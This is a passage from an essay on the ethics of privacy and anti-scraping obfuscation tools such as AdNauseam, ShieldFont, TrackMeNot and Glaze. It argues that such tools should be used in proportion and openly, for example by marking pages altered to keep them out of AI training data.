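Proportion matters even when the aim is good. AdNauseam's users object to surveillance, but a small shop that pays for their clicks may have done very little of it. Setting the add-on to click on fewer ads would reduce the shop's costs, and blocking the ads instead would avoid them. ShieldFont's aim is also reasonable, but it also harms blind readers, who have done nothing to its users.

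Openness is harder to apply, because labelling a decoy defeats its purpose. But protectors can disclose their method without identifying each false record, as the developers of TrackMeNot and Glaze do. People who only want to keep their work out of a model could also add a machine-readable notice to the page that they have altered it. A careful developer would then leave the page out, which would spare bystanders and give the owner what they wanted, while a careless developer who used it anyway would have had fair warning. The notice would be useless only to someone who wants the developer to train on the false data.
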